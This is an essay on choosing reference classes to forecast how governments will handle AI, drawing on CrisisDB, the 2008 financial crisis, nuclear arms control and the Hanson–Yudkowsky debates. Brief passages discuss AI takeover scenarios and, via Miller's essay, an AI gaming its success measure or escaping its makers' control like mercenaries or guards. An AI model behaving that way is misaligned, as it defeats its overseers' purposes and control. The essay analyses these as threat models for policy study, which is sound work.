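Noosphere89's rule was to forecast the typical outcome in a reference class and discount the extremes. The forecast is survival if the class is every danger that humanity as a whole has faced, but if the class is CrisisDB, it is revolution or civil war, with many of the powerful losing their positions and about an even chance that the population shrinks. The rule doesn't specify which class to use, and the same problem arises with the 2008 financial crisis.

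The two forecasts are compatible because one is about humanity and the other is about states. None of the 168 crises came close to ending humanity. But people who say that "we" usually muddle through are often thinking of their own country and its institutions, and CrisisDB gives little reason for confidence about those.

The rule would also give little weight to averted crises. The study includes four, about 2 per cent of its sample, and reports that there were others but that such cases are rare. That is reasonable in a forecast, but an official trying to prevent a civil war should still study the averted crises closely, because the median case mostly shows how prevention fails.

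CrisisDB is also relevant to whether a warning shot, a non-catastrophic event that reveals a larger future danger, would push governments to regulate AI. FJehn reports no correlation between the severity of a crisis and the amount of reform after it, and most crises led to no reform. Reform followed 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 per cent of the rest. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a revolution is an attempt to create new political institutions and a new constitution counts as a reform. The reforms in the data are also changes such as wider voting rights, which demand much more of a government than a safety rule for a dangerous technology.

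### Doubts about the cases and the codes

Historians notice wars more readily than near misses, which could make crises look far more destructive than they usually are. Suppose that 1,000 societies come under severe strain and 200 of them break down in violence. If historians record 90 per cent of the violent cases and 10 per cent of the quiet ones, the record will contain 180 violent cases and 80 quiet ones. Violence will appear to follow strain 69 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Historians are especially likely to miss successful prevention, because it may leave no visible crisis.

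The team tries to reduce this bias by defining crises broadly, which brings in cases that many historians would not call crises, such as a largely non-violent rivalry between ruling families in the Medang kingdom of Indonesia in the eighth century. The broad definition does reduce the bias, but nobody knows by how much. *Crises Averted* notes that crises are hard to define and that those which never fully developed are even harder to identify.

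The theory may have influenced the choice of cases too. Goldstone (2023), in *A review essay on End Times*, writes that Turchin and Hoyer's data are "specifically on countries that entered the crisis phase" of the theory's index of political stress. If so, the 75 per cent figure applies to societies already in serious trouble, and a forecaster would first have to show that a modern country is in similar trouble.

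Many of the codes rest on little evidence. For Tiwanaku, an Andean state whose people abandoned its capital about a thousand years ago, 15 of the 21 entries are "SU", Seshat's code for "suspected unknown", including those for civil war, revolution and all six reforms. The reform entries for the Classic Maya and Teotihuacan are also all unknown. Treating unknowns as absences would make early societies look calmer than they were and exaggerate how often crises passed without reform.

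A simple count of harms can also produce strange rankings, such as placing a change of rulers above the end of a city. Cahokia, a large settlement on the Mississippi, lost its population in the thirteenth century and lay abandoned for about 400 years. Its record marks two harms as present, population decline and collapse. The record for Wang Mang's seizure of power from China's Han dynasty marks three: an assassination, an uprising and elites' loss of rank. That count excludes the rebellion that killed Wang Mang in AD 23, because the record stops in AD 9.

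The theory has had a mixed reception. Goldstone, who admits to being "anything but an objective reviewer", says that historians tend to assume that any theory covering both medieval Muscovy and Ming China must be superficial or false. In *A Simple Desultory Analytic or How I Was Peter Turchind into Perdition*, albrt (2024) agrees with much of Turchin's politics but finds that *End Times* does not support its claims to scientific precision and that much of its argument does not use the database. FJehn says that the data do not support Turchin's idea that societies rise and fall in cycles, because the idea implies that states generally end in a major crisis, and they did not.

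Turchin's defenders point to his 2010 forecast that the United States was heading for political instability, which Goldstone considers borne out by the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. But this is a single success, and the prediction was broad. The team's better defence is that the theory covers only why crises begin, not how they end. The averted cases support limiting it in this way, since neither Rome nor England was short of money in the way the theory predicts. These societies may have escaped because they were under less pressure to begin with, which *Crises Averted* acknowledges it did not measure.

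Finally, the sample ends in the early twentieth century, and most of its states depended mainly on farming. Famine and plague killed people on a scale that rich countries have since learned to prevent. FJehn reports that severe crises were as likely in 1850 as in 1000 BC, whereas some improvement should have appeared before 1900 if stronger institutions made crises milder. But most public health systems, welfare states and universal voting rights came after 1850, so we can infer little about their effect from the lack of an earlier trend. States with more complex administrations also tended to reform less, which is discouraging for modern governments. Hoyer's team plans to extend the data to the present, which would show whether crises of the past century resemble the earlier ones.

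## The 2008 financial crisis and the choice of comparable cases

The 2008 financial crisis is too recent to be in CrisisDB, but few crises have a fuller record of what officials knew beforehand and did afterwards. Regulators did little to prevent it, then rescued the banking system within weeks and on an enormous scale. A forecaster could therefore use this one case to predict either little action or a fast, large response, and would still have to decide what a banking panic has in common with AI.

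### Warnings before the crisis

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay. Firms trade some derivatives on exchanges and arrange others privately, or "over the counter". *Lessons Learned?*, a teaching case on the episode, puts the notional value of the private market at $29 trillion in 1998. Notional value is the amount the parties use to calculate their payments, so the money at risk was much smaller.

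Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wanted to ask the public whether the derivatives market needed new rules. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, Lawrence Summers of the Treasury telephoned her and reportedly said that 13 bankers in his office expected the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. The CFTC published its questions anyway on 7 May 1998. According to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement of "grave concerns" the same day.

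Officials soon got something close to a warning when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with derivatives positions worth more than $1 trillion on paper, nearly collapsed in September 1998. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 banks and brokers to put in about $3.6 billion to save it. A month later Congress barred the CFTC from writing new rules on private derivatives for six months. In 2000 Congress exempted these derivatives from the agency's oversight and, as the advocacy group Better Markets (2025) notes, dropped a long-standing requirement that financial products serve the public interest.

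The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, private contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities. Its federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks. When the securities lost value, AIG could not raise the cash its customers demanded.

Two of Born's opponents later gave different accounts of their resistance. Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* reports that Levitt wished regulators had done more, while Rubin said he had favoured closer scrutiny but had not thought it politically feasible. Better evidence might have changed the minds of officials who failed to see the danger, but it would not have been enough if Rubin is right that closer scrutiny was politically infeasible.

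The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded in January 2011 that the crisis was avoidable and that financiers and regulators had ignored warnings. It also found that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it" (quoted on the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2011). For example, the SEC could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, and the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup.

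There are reasons to be careful with this verdict. CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reported four dissenters, and Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, quotes a newspaper account that only Democrats supported the majority's findings. Born was a commissioner, and Born (2013) endorsed the commission's conclusions and blamed thirty years of pressure to deregulate. The commissioners also knew that a crisis had followed. Born had warned about derivatives, which were one of several causes, and the bankers in Summers's office had warned that regulation would cause a crisis. An inquiry that starts from a disaster does not count equally confident warnings that no disaster followed.

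### Rescue and reform

Once the panic began, officials moved much faster. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. The House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund on 29 September, share prices plunged, and Congress passed an amended version on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman failed. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets. Within two weeks it decided instead to put $125 billion of capital directly into nine large banks, shortly after the British government announced a similar scheme.

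The rescue had significant flaws. Many economists think letting Lehman fail was a costly mistake, although the officials involved said they had no legal way to save it, and American unemployment still reached 10 per cent in October 2009. But the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated in 2010 that the country would have had about 8.5 million fewer jobs without the government's response. Because they had to model what would have happened in that case, their figure is a better guide to the likely scale of the benefit than to its exact size.

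Permanent reform took longer. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 brought most private derivatives under the CFTC and the SEC, 12 years after Born raised the question. It also created a council of regulators to look for risks that no single agency covered. Basel III, an agreement among central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, raised the common equity (shareholders' money) that banks must hold from 2 per cent of their risk-weighted assets to 4.5 per cent, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, for a total of 7 per cent. Banks had until 2019 to comply in full. In 2018 Congress relaxed supervision of mid-sized American banks, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

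Anyone who uses 2008 to forecast a response must therefore say whether the forecast concerns prevention or rescue. The rescue succeeded partly because of conditions that a different emergency might lack. The Federal Reserve had held emergency lending powers since the 1930s, it could create money within hours, and new capital can save a failing bank. If an AI system did irreversible harm, or did harm before officials could meet, the relevant precedent would be how institutions performed at preventing the 2008 crisis.

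### Six tests of similarity

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled events that resembled the invention of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises the early results. Unlike Noosphere89, Muehlhauser and Sinick defined what they meant by a similar case, listing six features of AGI that a useful precedent should share.

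They gave no scores, but their comments are specific enough to score. The table compares the financial crisis with the eradication of smallpox, with one point for a clear match and half a point for a partial one.

| Feature of AGI | 2008 crisis | Points | Smallpox eradication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May become a threat at an unpredictable time | Surprising when it came, though financial crises recur | 1 | Disease known for millennia | 0 |
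| World has very little experience of it | New in degree, not in kind | 0 | First eradication of a disease, though some countries had eliminated this one | ½ |
| May require difficult global coordination | Difficult coordination, but mostly within one country | ½ | Difficult global coordination | 1 |
| May require much careful work in advance | Unknown | – | Yes, but mostly complete before the campaign began | ½ |
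| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Reputations at stake, but not lives | ½ | Countries could stop paying for vaccination | ½ |
| Failure is a global disaster, success a global benefit | Very costly, but far less than AGI might be | ½ | About 2 million deaths a year by 1966 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2½ of 5** | | **3½ of 6** |

On this count smallpox resembles AGI slightly more than the financial crisis does. Yet Muehlhauser and Sinick judged smallpox not especially relevant, while they took the crisis as "some small reason to be concerned" about how policy-makers would manage AGI. They may be right, since an old and familiar disease is a poor test of how governments handle surprises. But their judgement depends on weighting some features more than others, and they never stated the weights. The choice of case matters because institutions handled smallpox well and the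 financial crisis badly.

They excluded two more cases largely because the expected damage was too small. Estimates of the losses from geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, ranged from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the highest estimate comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with the roughly $13 trillion that the financial crisis cost Americans. They argued that climate change would mainly harm poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers had less personal reason to act. Such incentives directly affect how institutions behave, but the size of the damage affects it only if officials try harder when more is at stake, which the study did not test.

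Sinick noted that the crisis hurt a very broad range of people, including many with power, yet they failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials seemed overconfident and neglected unlikely but severe outcomes, as when Summers and others dismissed Born's warnings. Some risks were no agency's responsibility, so each agency could assume that another would handle them. Sinick thought that people who considered the risk from AI small might reason in the same way. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption, in the fifth row of the table, that policy-makers have strong incentives to deal with the risk.

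Muehlhauser and Sinick called their findings initial and drew no confident conclusions. Sinick based his view of the crisis on one book, Blinder's *After the Music Stopped*, and the summary covers the causes of the crisis but not the rescue. The work on the Cuban missile crisis, the ozone layer and cyberwarfare was even more limited. Sinick was also generally more hopeful than this case suggests. According to *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he expected the world's elites to handle AI about as well as human limitations allowed. Muehlhauser's own answer to whether they would handle it "just fine" was "probably not".

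### One case in many classes

Philosophers have long discussed disagreements like the one over smallpox. John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but neither is enough to decide whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

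Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give a precise definition. A case e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F is more common in one than in the other:

P(F | S₁) ≠ P(F | S₂).

In one of their examples, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99 per cent if the class is everyone at the rodeo, 10 per cent if it is the scouts and 33 per cent if it is the Canadians. Reichenbach's advice does not help, because the narrowest class, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred.

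Alfred must have paid, although Roth and Tolbert present this as a stalemate. Only ten people paid, and if Alfred had not been one of them, the nine scouts and two Canadians who did pay would be eleven different people. This answer requires all three counts and knowledge of how the groups overlap, so nobody could reach it just by picking the most relevant class. A historian comparing financial crises, epidemics and arms races has no such counts.

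Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies, and that the basic notion is the probability of one thing given another. "The chance that governments handle AI well" is therefore incomplete until the speaker adds a condition, which could be that AI is a new technology, a threat experts disagree about, or a product with rich companies behind it.

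Repeated predictions make the problem easier. Suppose two models of hospital readmission agree about most patients, but in one group of 400 the first gives each patient a 20 per cent chance of returning and the second gives 50 per cent. If the hospital finds after twelve weeks that 90 of them have returned, the second model is badly wrong about this group, and its designers can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that two models that both pass such checks can't disagree widely about many people. Railway planners could settle the choice between uplifts of 12, 19 and 40 per cent in the same way, once enough new railways had been built. The arrival of AGI is a single case, and Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the original problem remains for such cases.

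### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2005 about whether AI has a reference class at all. In an email exchange that year, Yudkowsky maintained that the outside view needs past cases so alike that they are nearly repeated draws from one distribution. He argued that people who invent a class after forming an opinion will choose and remember examples that fit it. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he wrote that "Outside views are fast and cheap and introduce few opportunities to make errors," and that selecting analogies is a different activity. Hanson (2005) replied in the same piece that Kahneman and Lovallo did not set such a strict condition, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He proposed counting how often events came true when someone had predicted them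 as unlike anything before. Yudkowsky thought that class was a perfect example of choosing cases to fit an opinion.

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) applied the method to four moments when growth sped up sharply: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another was perhaps overdue, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. Since early adopters seemed to gain a smaller advantage each time, he thought it unlikely that one AI "in some basement" would take over the world.

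Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Another LessWrong writer had grouped AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared AI to farming and industry. Yudkowsky could compare it to the origin of life and conclude that people who expected little change would look absurdly conservative. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that their reference class had been the right one.

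Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for cases like student essays. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day before the deadline, which is also when they said they usually finished. In such cases, he argued, the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. However, a class of past cases can meet that condition only because its members have so little in common. Smallpox and a banking panic, for example, are so different that AI might differ from either no more than they differ from each other. The median of such a mixed class is a poor guide to any of its members.

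Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had offered many other arguments about AI. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but thought the 2008 post had done so by treating arguments for an exception as excuses. Hanson also described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He argued that both rely on abstractions, that the outside view uses simpler ones with a longer record of success, and that Yudkowsky's own abstractions, such as "self-improving", needed a record too. *Test Near, Apply Far*, a related post by Hanson from 2008, advises against inventing concepts that apply only to distant things (summarised in MinibearRex, 2012).

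Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once recommended the outside view but came to think that the term did more harm than good. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists practices that people defended under that name, including extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by intuition and dismissing ideas because they sound strange. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. In the rest, people were relying on a reputation that experiments had earned for a different method. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and he still recommended reference classes where good ones exist.

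Under Kokotajlo's rule, much of the reasoning in the slow-takeoff post could not be called an outside view. Its forecast of misinformation is an analogy, and its doubts about worried alignment researchers are a correction for bias. Some of Kokotajlo's readers found the distinction between inside and outside views useful and thought it was enough to warn people against trusting outside views too much. Neither a warning nor a ban on the term would identify the right reference class, but a ban would let readers see when a forecast was not based on a count of past cases.

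### Using several classes

A forecaster can consult several classes instead of defending one. Suppose that regulators acted in time in 10 per cent of cases involving new financial products, 40 per cent of cases involving industrial hazards and 80 per cent of cases involving familiar diseases. (The figures are invented.) If the forecaster thinks AI most like the financial products and gives the classes weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the combined estimate is

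(0.5 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.33.

Someone who reverses the weights gets 54 per cent. The two still disagree, but by 21 points instead of 70, and each can see which judgement causes the difference.

The weights still require judgement, and Kokotajlo warned that the forecasting research does not support blending methods by intuition. One safeguard is to choose the reference classes and weights before looking at the results. This works better for a planned railway than for historical cases, because everyone who compares AI with 2008 already knows how 2008 went. The forecaster David Manheim similarly argues in *Multitudinous outside views* that the best class often becomes obvious only in retrospect.

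Hanson's advice to test abstractions nearby suggests that researchers could do a better check by scoring many past threats on MIRI's six features, without looking at how governments responded, and then seeing whether threats with similar scores met similar responses. If they did, the features would be worth using for AI; otherwise, the scores in the table above would mean very little, whichever case scored higher.

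### Two recent choices of precedent

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor aim to describe "the median outcome" and compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, which would give institutions time to adjust.

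As precedents for the response itself, they cite industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and clothing. Regulators eventually made companies bear the costs of their own carelessness, and this kind of competition ended. In finance, they cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices that automated trading is thought to have helped cause. Regulators then introduced new automatic pauses in trading. For accidents, they prefer nuclear power to nuclear weapons as a comparison, and they leave out military AI. They also acknowledge an unfavourable case, social media, where regulators acted slowly and researchers still dispute how much harm the companies' algorithms did.

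These precedents are more hopeful than 2008, but in them reform also followed disaster. The new trading rules came after the crash, and New York rewrote its factory laws after the Triangle fire of 1911 killed 146 garment workers. These cases support optimism about AI only if its early accidents are survivable.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that the economist James Miller wrote with extensive help from AI for the journal *SuperIntelligence*, takes the opposite approach. It lists thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with historical disasters. These include the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and the Incas, and the Praetorian Guard's auction of the throne of the Roman emperors it was meant to protect. Miller also draws on the financial crisis. Credit rating agencies gave top marks to securities that issuers had designed to satisfy the agencies'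 models, much as an AI system might satisfy a measure of success while defeating its purpose. Large banks became so central that governments had the legal power to close them but could not do so in practice, and Miller fears the same could happen with AI.

Miller chose these cases because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often such failures happen. To estimate that, he would also need cases of rulers whose guards stayed loyal. Even some of his examples ended with the employer in control: Carthage defeated its rebellious mercenaries, and an Ottoman sultan destroyed the Janissaries, his unruly elite infantry, in 1826. The essay can show that each kind of failure is possible and how it unfolds. This is useful for designing safeguards and answers the objection that such dangers belong only to science fiction.

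The choice of precedents in both works follows from a prior belief about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor study tools because they regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, while Miller studies conquerors and mercenaries because he expects an agent more capable than its makers. The history of electricity or the Aztecs cannot settle who is right, because the disagreement is about what AI systems will be able to do and whether people will be able to stop them.

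### Famous failures and routine work

All these comparisons rely on memorable events, and people remember governments mostly for their failures. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* listed more routine examples, including good official weather forecasts and a statistical model that helped New York City decide which buildings its fire inspectors should visit. If most of what institutions do resembles these examples, famous crises make institutions look worse than they are.

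During the financial crisis, in 2009 and 2010, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which guarantees American bank deposits, dealt with 297 failed banks, and no depositor lost any insured money. Few people outside banking noticed. Judging American regulators only by Lehman and AIG would leave out this record.

Routine competence is weaker evidence of how institutions will handle new threats, however. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, and the deposit insurer had about 75 years of practice at a job that was clearly its own. By contrast, when the CFTC asked about private derivatives in 1998, the market was growing quickly, other regulators disputed the agency's right to ask, and the industry warned of disaster if the agency continued.

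## The nuclear rivalry and the evidence of survived dangers

When American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, no government had any experience of controlling atomic weapons. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) recalls that many people in the 1940s expected nuclear war to follow quickly unless governments agreed on a ban or on international control. Governments agreed on neither, yet more than eighty years later no state has used an atomic weapon in war again. Someone who scores institutions by the damage would rate this response highly, and much higher than someone who looks at what governments agreed and how long they took.

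### The plan for a world atomic authority

The first proposals for international control of nuclear weapons came before the bomb was built. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union, and warned of an arms race. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, traces how such ideas became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

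In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed the most detailed plan. Its consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not work. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the arrangement broke down.

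President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch presented a harsher version at the United Nations on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

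Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Talks continued until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

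Zaidi and Dafoe think that better negotiators would probably have failed too. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years, and one of their war plans assumed a monopoly until 1956. Even with goodwill, any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to target.

Several American generals instead favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. But the American public was tired of war, planners did not know where the Soviet facilities were, and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

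A forecaster in 1945 who followed Noosphere89's rule and discounted both extremes, a world authority and a preventive war, would have been right. Zaidi and Dafoe describe much of the policymaking by governments as "muddling through". But the same forecaster would have been surprised to see the most powerful country officially offer to give up its best weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is close to a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to learn more from how officials formed beliefs and made decisions than from how the episode ended.

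### From Cuba to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and his advisers prepared for an invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey. Letters between the two men had taken hours to arrive.

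The main agreements came after this fright. The table sets them beside the earlier attempts.

| Step | Date | Time since Hiroshima | What it achieved | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | 10 months | No agreement | Everything |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | 12 years | A body to promote and inspect civil nuclear work | Existing weapons |
| Hotline | June 1963 | 18 years | A direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow | Any limit on weapons |
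| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 years | An end to American, Soviet and British tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests; France and China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 23 years | A promise by most other states never to acquire nuclear weapons | The arsenals of the five states that had already tested |

Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 and stalled over inspections inside the Soviet Union, much as the Baruch Plan had. Negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which are the hardest to detect from abroad, and then finished the text in less than two weeks. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

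The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In 1963, Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty probably helped limit the spread, along with American promises to defend allies and the high cost of a weapons programme. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they kept building until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

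How quickly the nuclear powers reached agreements depends on the starting date. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* estimates that about four years would pass between leaders becoming alarmed about AI and a signed agreement, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight. The estimate is based on five reference classes and adjusted because frightened leaders should negotiate quickly. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban crisis, the test ban nine months after it and the Non-Proliferation Treaty less than six years after it, which is consistent with the estimate. But the danger was already plain after Hiroshima, and even the hotline came 18 years after the bombing.

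*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on the Baruch Plan and superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The dates in the table fit that lesson, but it is less clear whether the lesson applies to AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that some people see the comparison as a distraction from what is new about AI, and that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years.

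Zaidi and Dafoe list relevant differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A country can detect another's nuclear tests from outside its borders, while AI development is harder to verify. Extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, so a superpower loses little by accepting a limit, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Atomic bombs had also destroyed two cities before the talks of 1946 began, whereas governments may have to make rules for AI without any such demonstration of its dangers.

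### How close the near misses came

On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives two versions of what happened on board. In one, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing.

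Two later alarms came from warning systems. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a nuclear missile. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched its own weapons in response.

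Specialists disagree about how to interpret much the same evidence. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) conclude that the world has been lucky, and they reject the common view that the decades since 1945 vindicate nuclear deterrence. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and argues that none came close to nuclear war. The number of cases is also uncertain. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett counts 12 cases in which leaders used or may have considered using nuclear weapons, and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

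Kennedy thought the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. The engineer Martin Hellman, whose model Baum and colleagues describe, put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and gave the same range for the chance that first use grows into full-scale war. Multiplying the two gives a 1 to 25 per cent chance that such a crisis ends in full-scale nuclear war.

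In the MIRI study, Jonah Sinick argued tentatively that even a risk of about 1 per cent would count against the people in charge. They had the strongest personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war and still made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. The argument holds for most of the disputed estimates, because a 1 per cent chance of killing hundreds of millions of people is an enormous risk to accept in a dispute over missiles in Cuba. It would fail only if Tertrais is right and the risk was far lower.

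Hellman also estimated how often such crises arise. He counted three events that might have started one, or about 0.06 a year, and one of the three became a crisis. That makes 0.02 crises a year and, with the range above, between 0.0002 and 0.005 full-scale wars a year. The chance of at least one event in *t* years at a constant rate λ is

1 − e^(−λt),

so over fifty years the chance of full-scale war from this cause alone is between 1 and 22 per cent. Baum and colleagues object that one more or one fewer event in so small a sample would change the rate noticeably. They decline to give a probability of their own, since it would take too much guesswork.

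### What a clean record shows

Suppose the world has been through fifty dangerous episodes since 1945, each independent of the others and carrying a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war. The chance of getting through all fifty without a nuclear war is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. At that level of risk, avoiding nuclear war so far would be slightly lucky but not surprising.

A statistician can also ask how high the risk could be before a clean record became hard to believe. The usual threshold is the risk *p* at which a run of *n* successes has only a 5 per cent chance:

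(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

With twenty episodes, the upper limit is about 14 per cent per episode. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials, gives 15. With fifty episodes, the limit falls to about 6 per cent. The true risk could be anywhere below these limits.

Someone who starts with several possible levels of risk in mind will read the same evidence differently. The table starts with three equally likely levels and applies Bayes's theorem, which shifts belief towards the levels that make the evidence more likely.

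| Risk per episode | Chance of surviving fifty | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 33% | 72% |
| 2% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 33% | 0.4% |

The clean record is real evidence because it nearly rules out the 10 per cent risk. It does much less to distinguish 2 per cent from 0.1 per cent, although the first is twenty times the second. Before seeing the record, this forecaster would have put the chance of at least one nuclear war in fifty episodes at 56 per cent. After seeing it, the forecaster would put the chance for the next fifty at 21 per cent. Yet the typical episode ends in survival in every row of the table.

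Real episodes are neither identical nor independent. If the Cuban crisis carried a risk of one in three and the other 49 episodes carried none, the chance of survival was 67 per cent, and counting the harmless episodes would make the world look safer than it was. The risk may also have changed over time, and *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues that it has fallen. A commenter there agrees that warning systems have probably become more reliable, but says that China's adoption of a launch-on-warning policy, under which a country fires before incoming missiles land, may have raised the overall risk of an accident by half or more.

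### The anthropic shadow

A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so every history is written in a world where none has happened. This could produce an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. An *Atlantic* article quoted in *The Athropic Shadow* (2018) gives the example of impact craters. Earth has craters 100 miles wide from the past billion years and none 600 miles wide, but an impact that large would have left nobody to find the crater.

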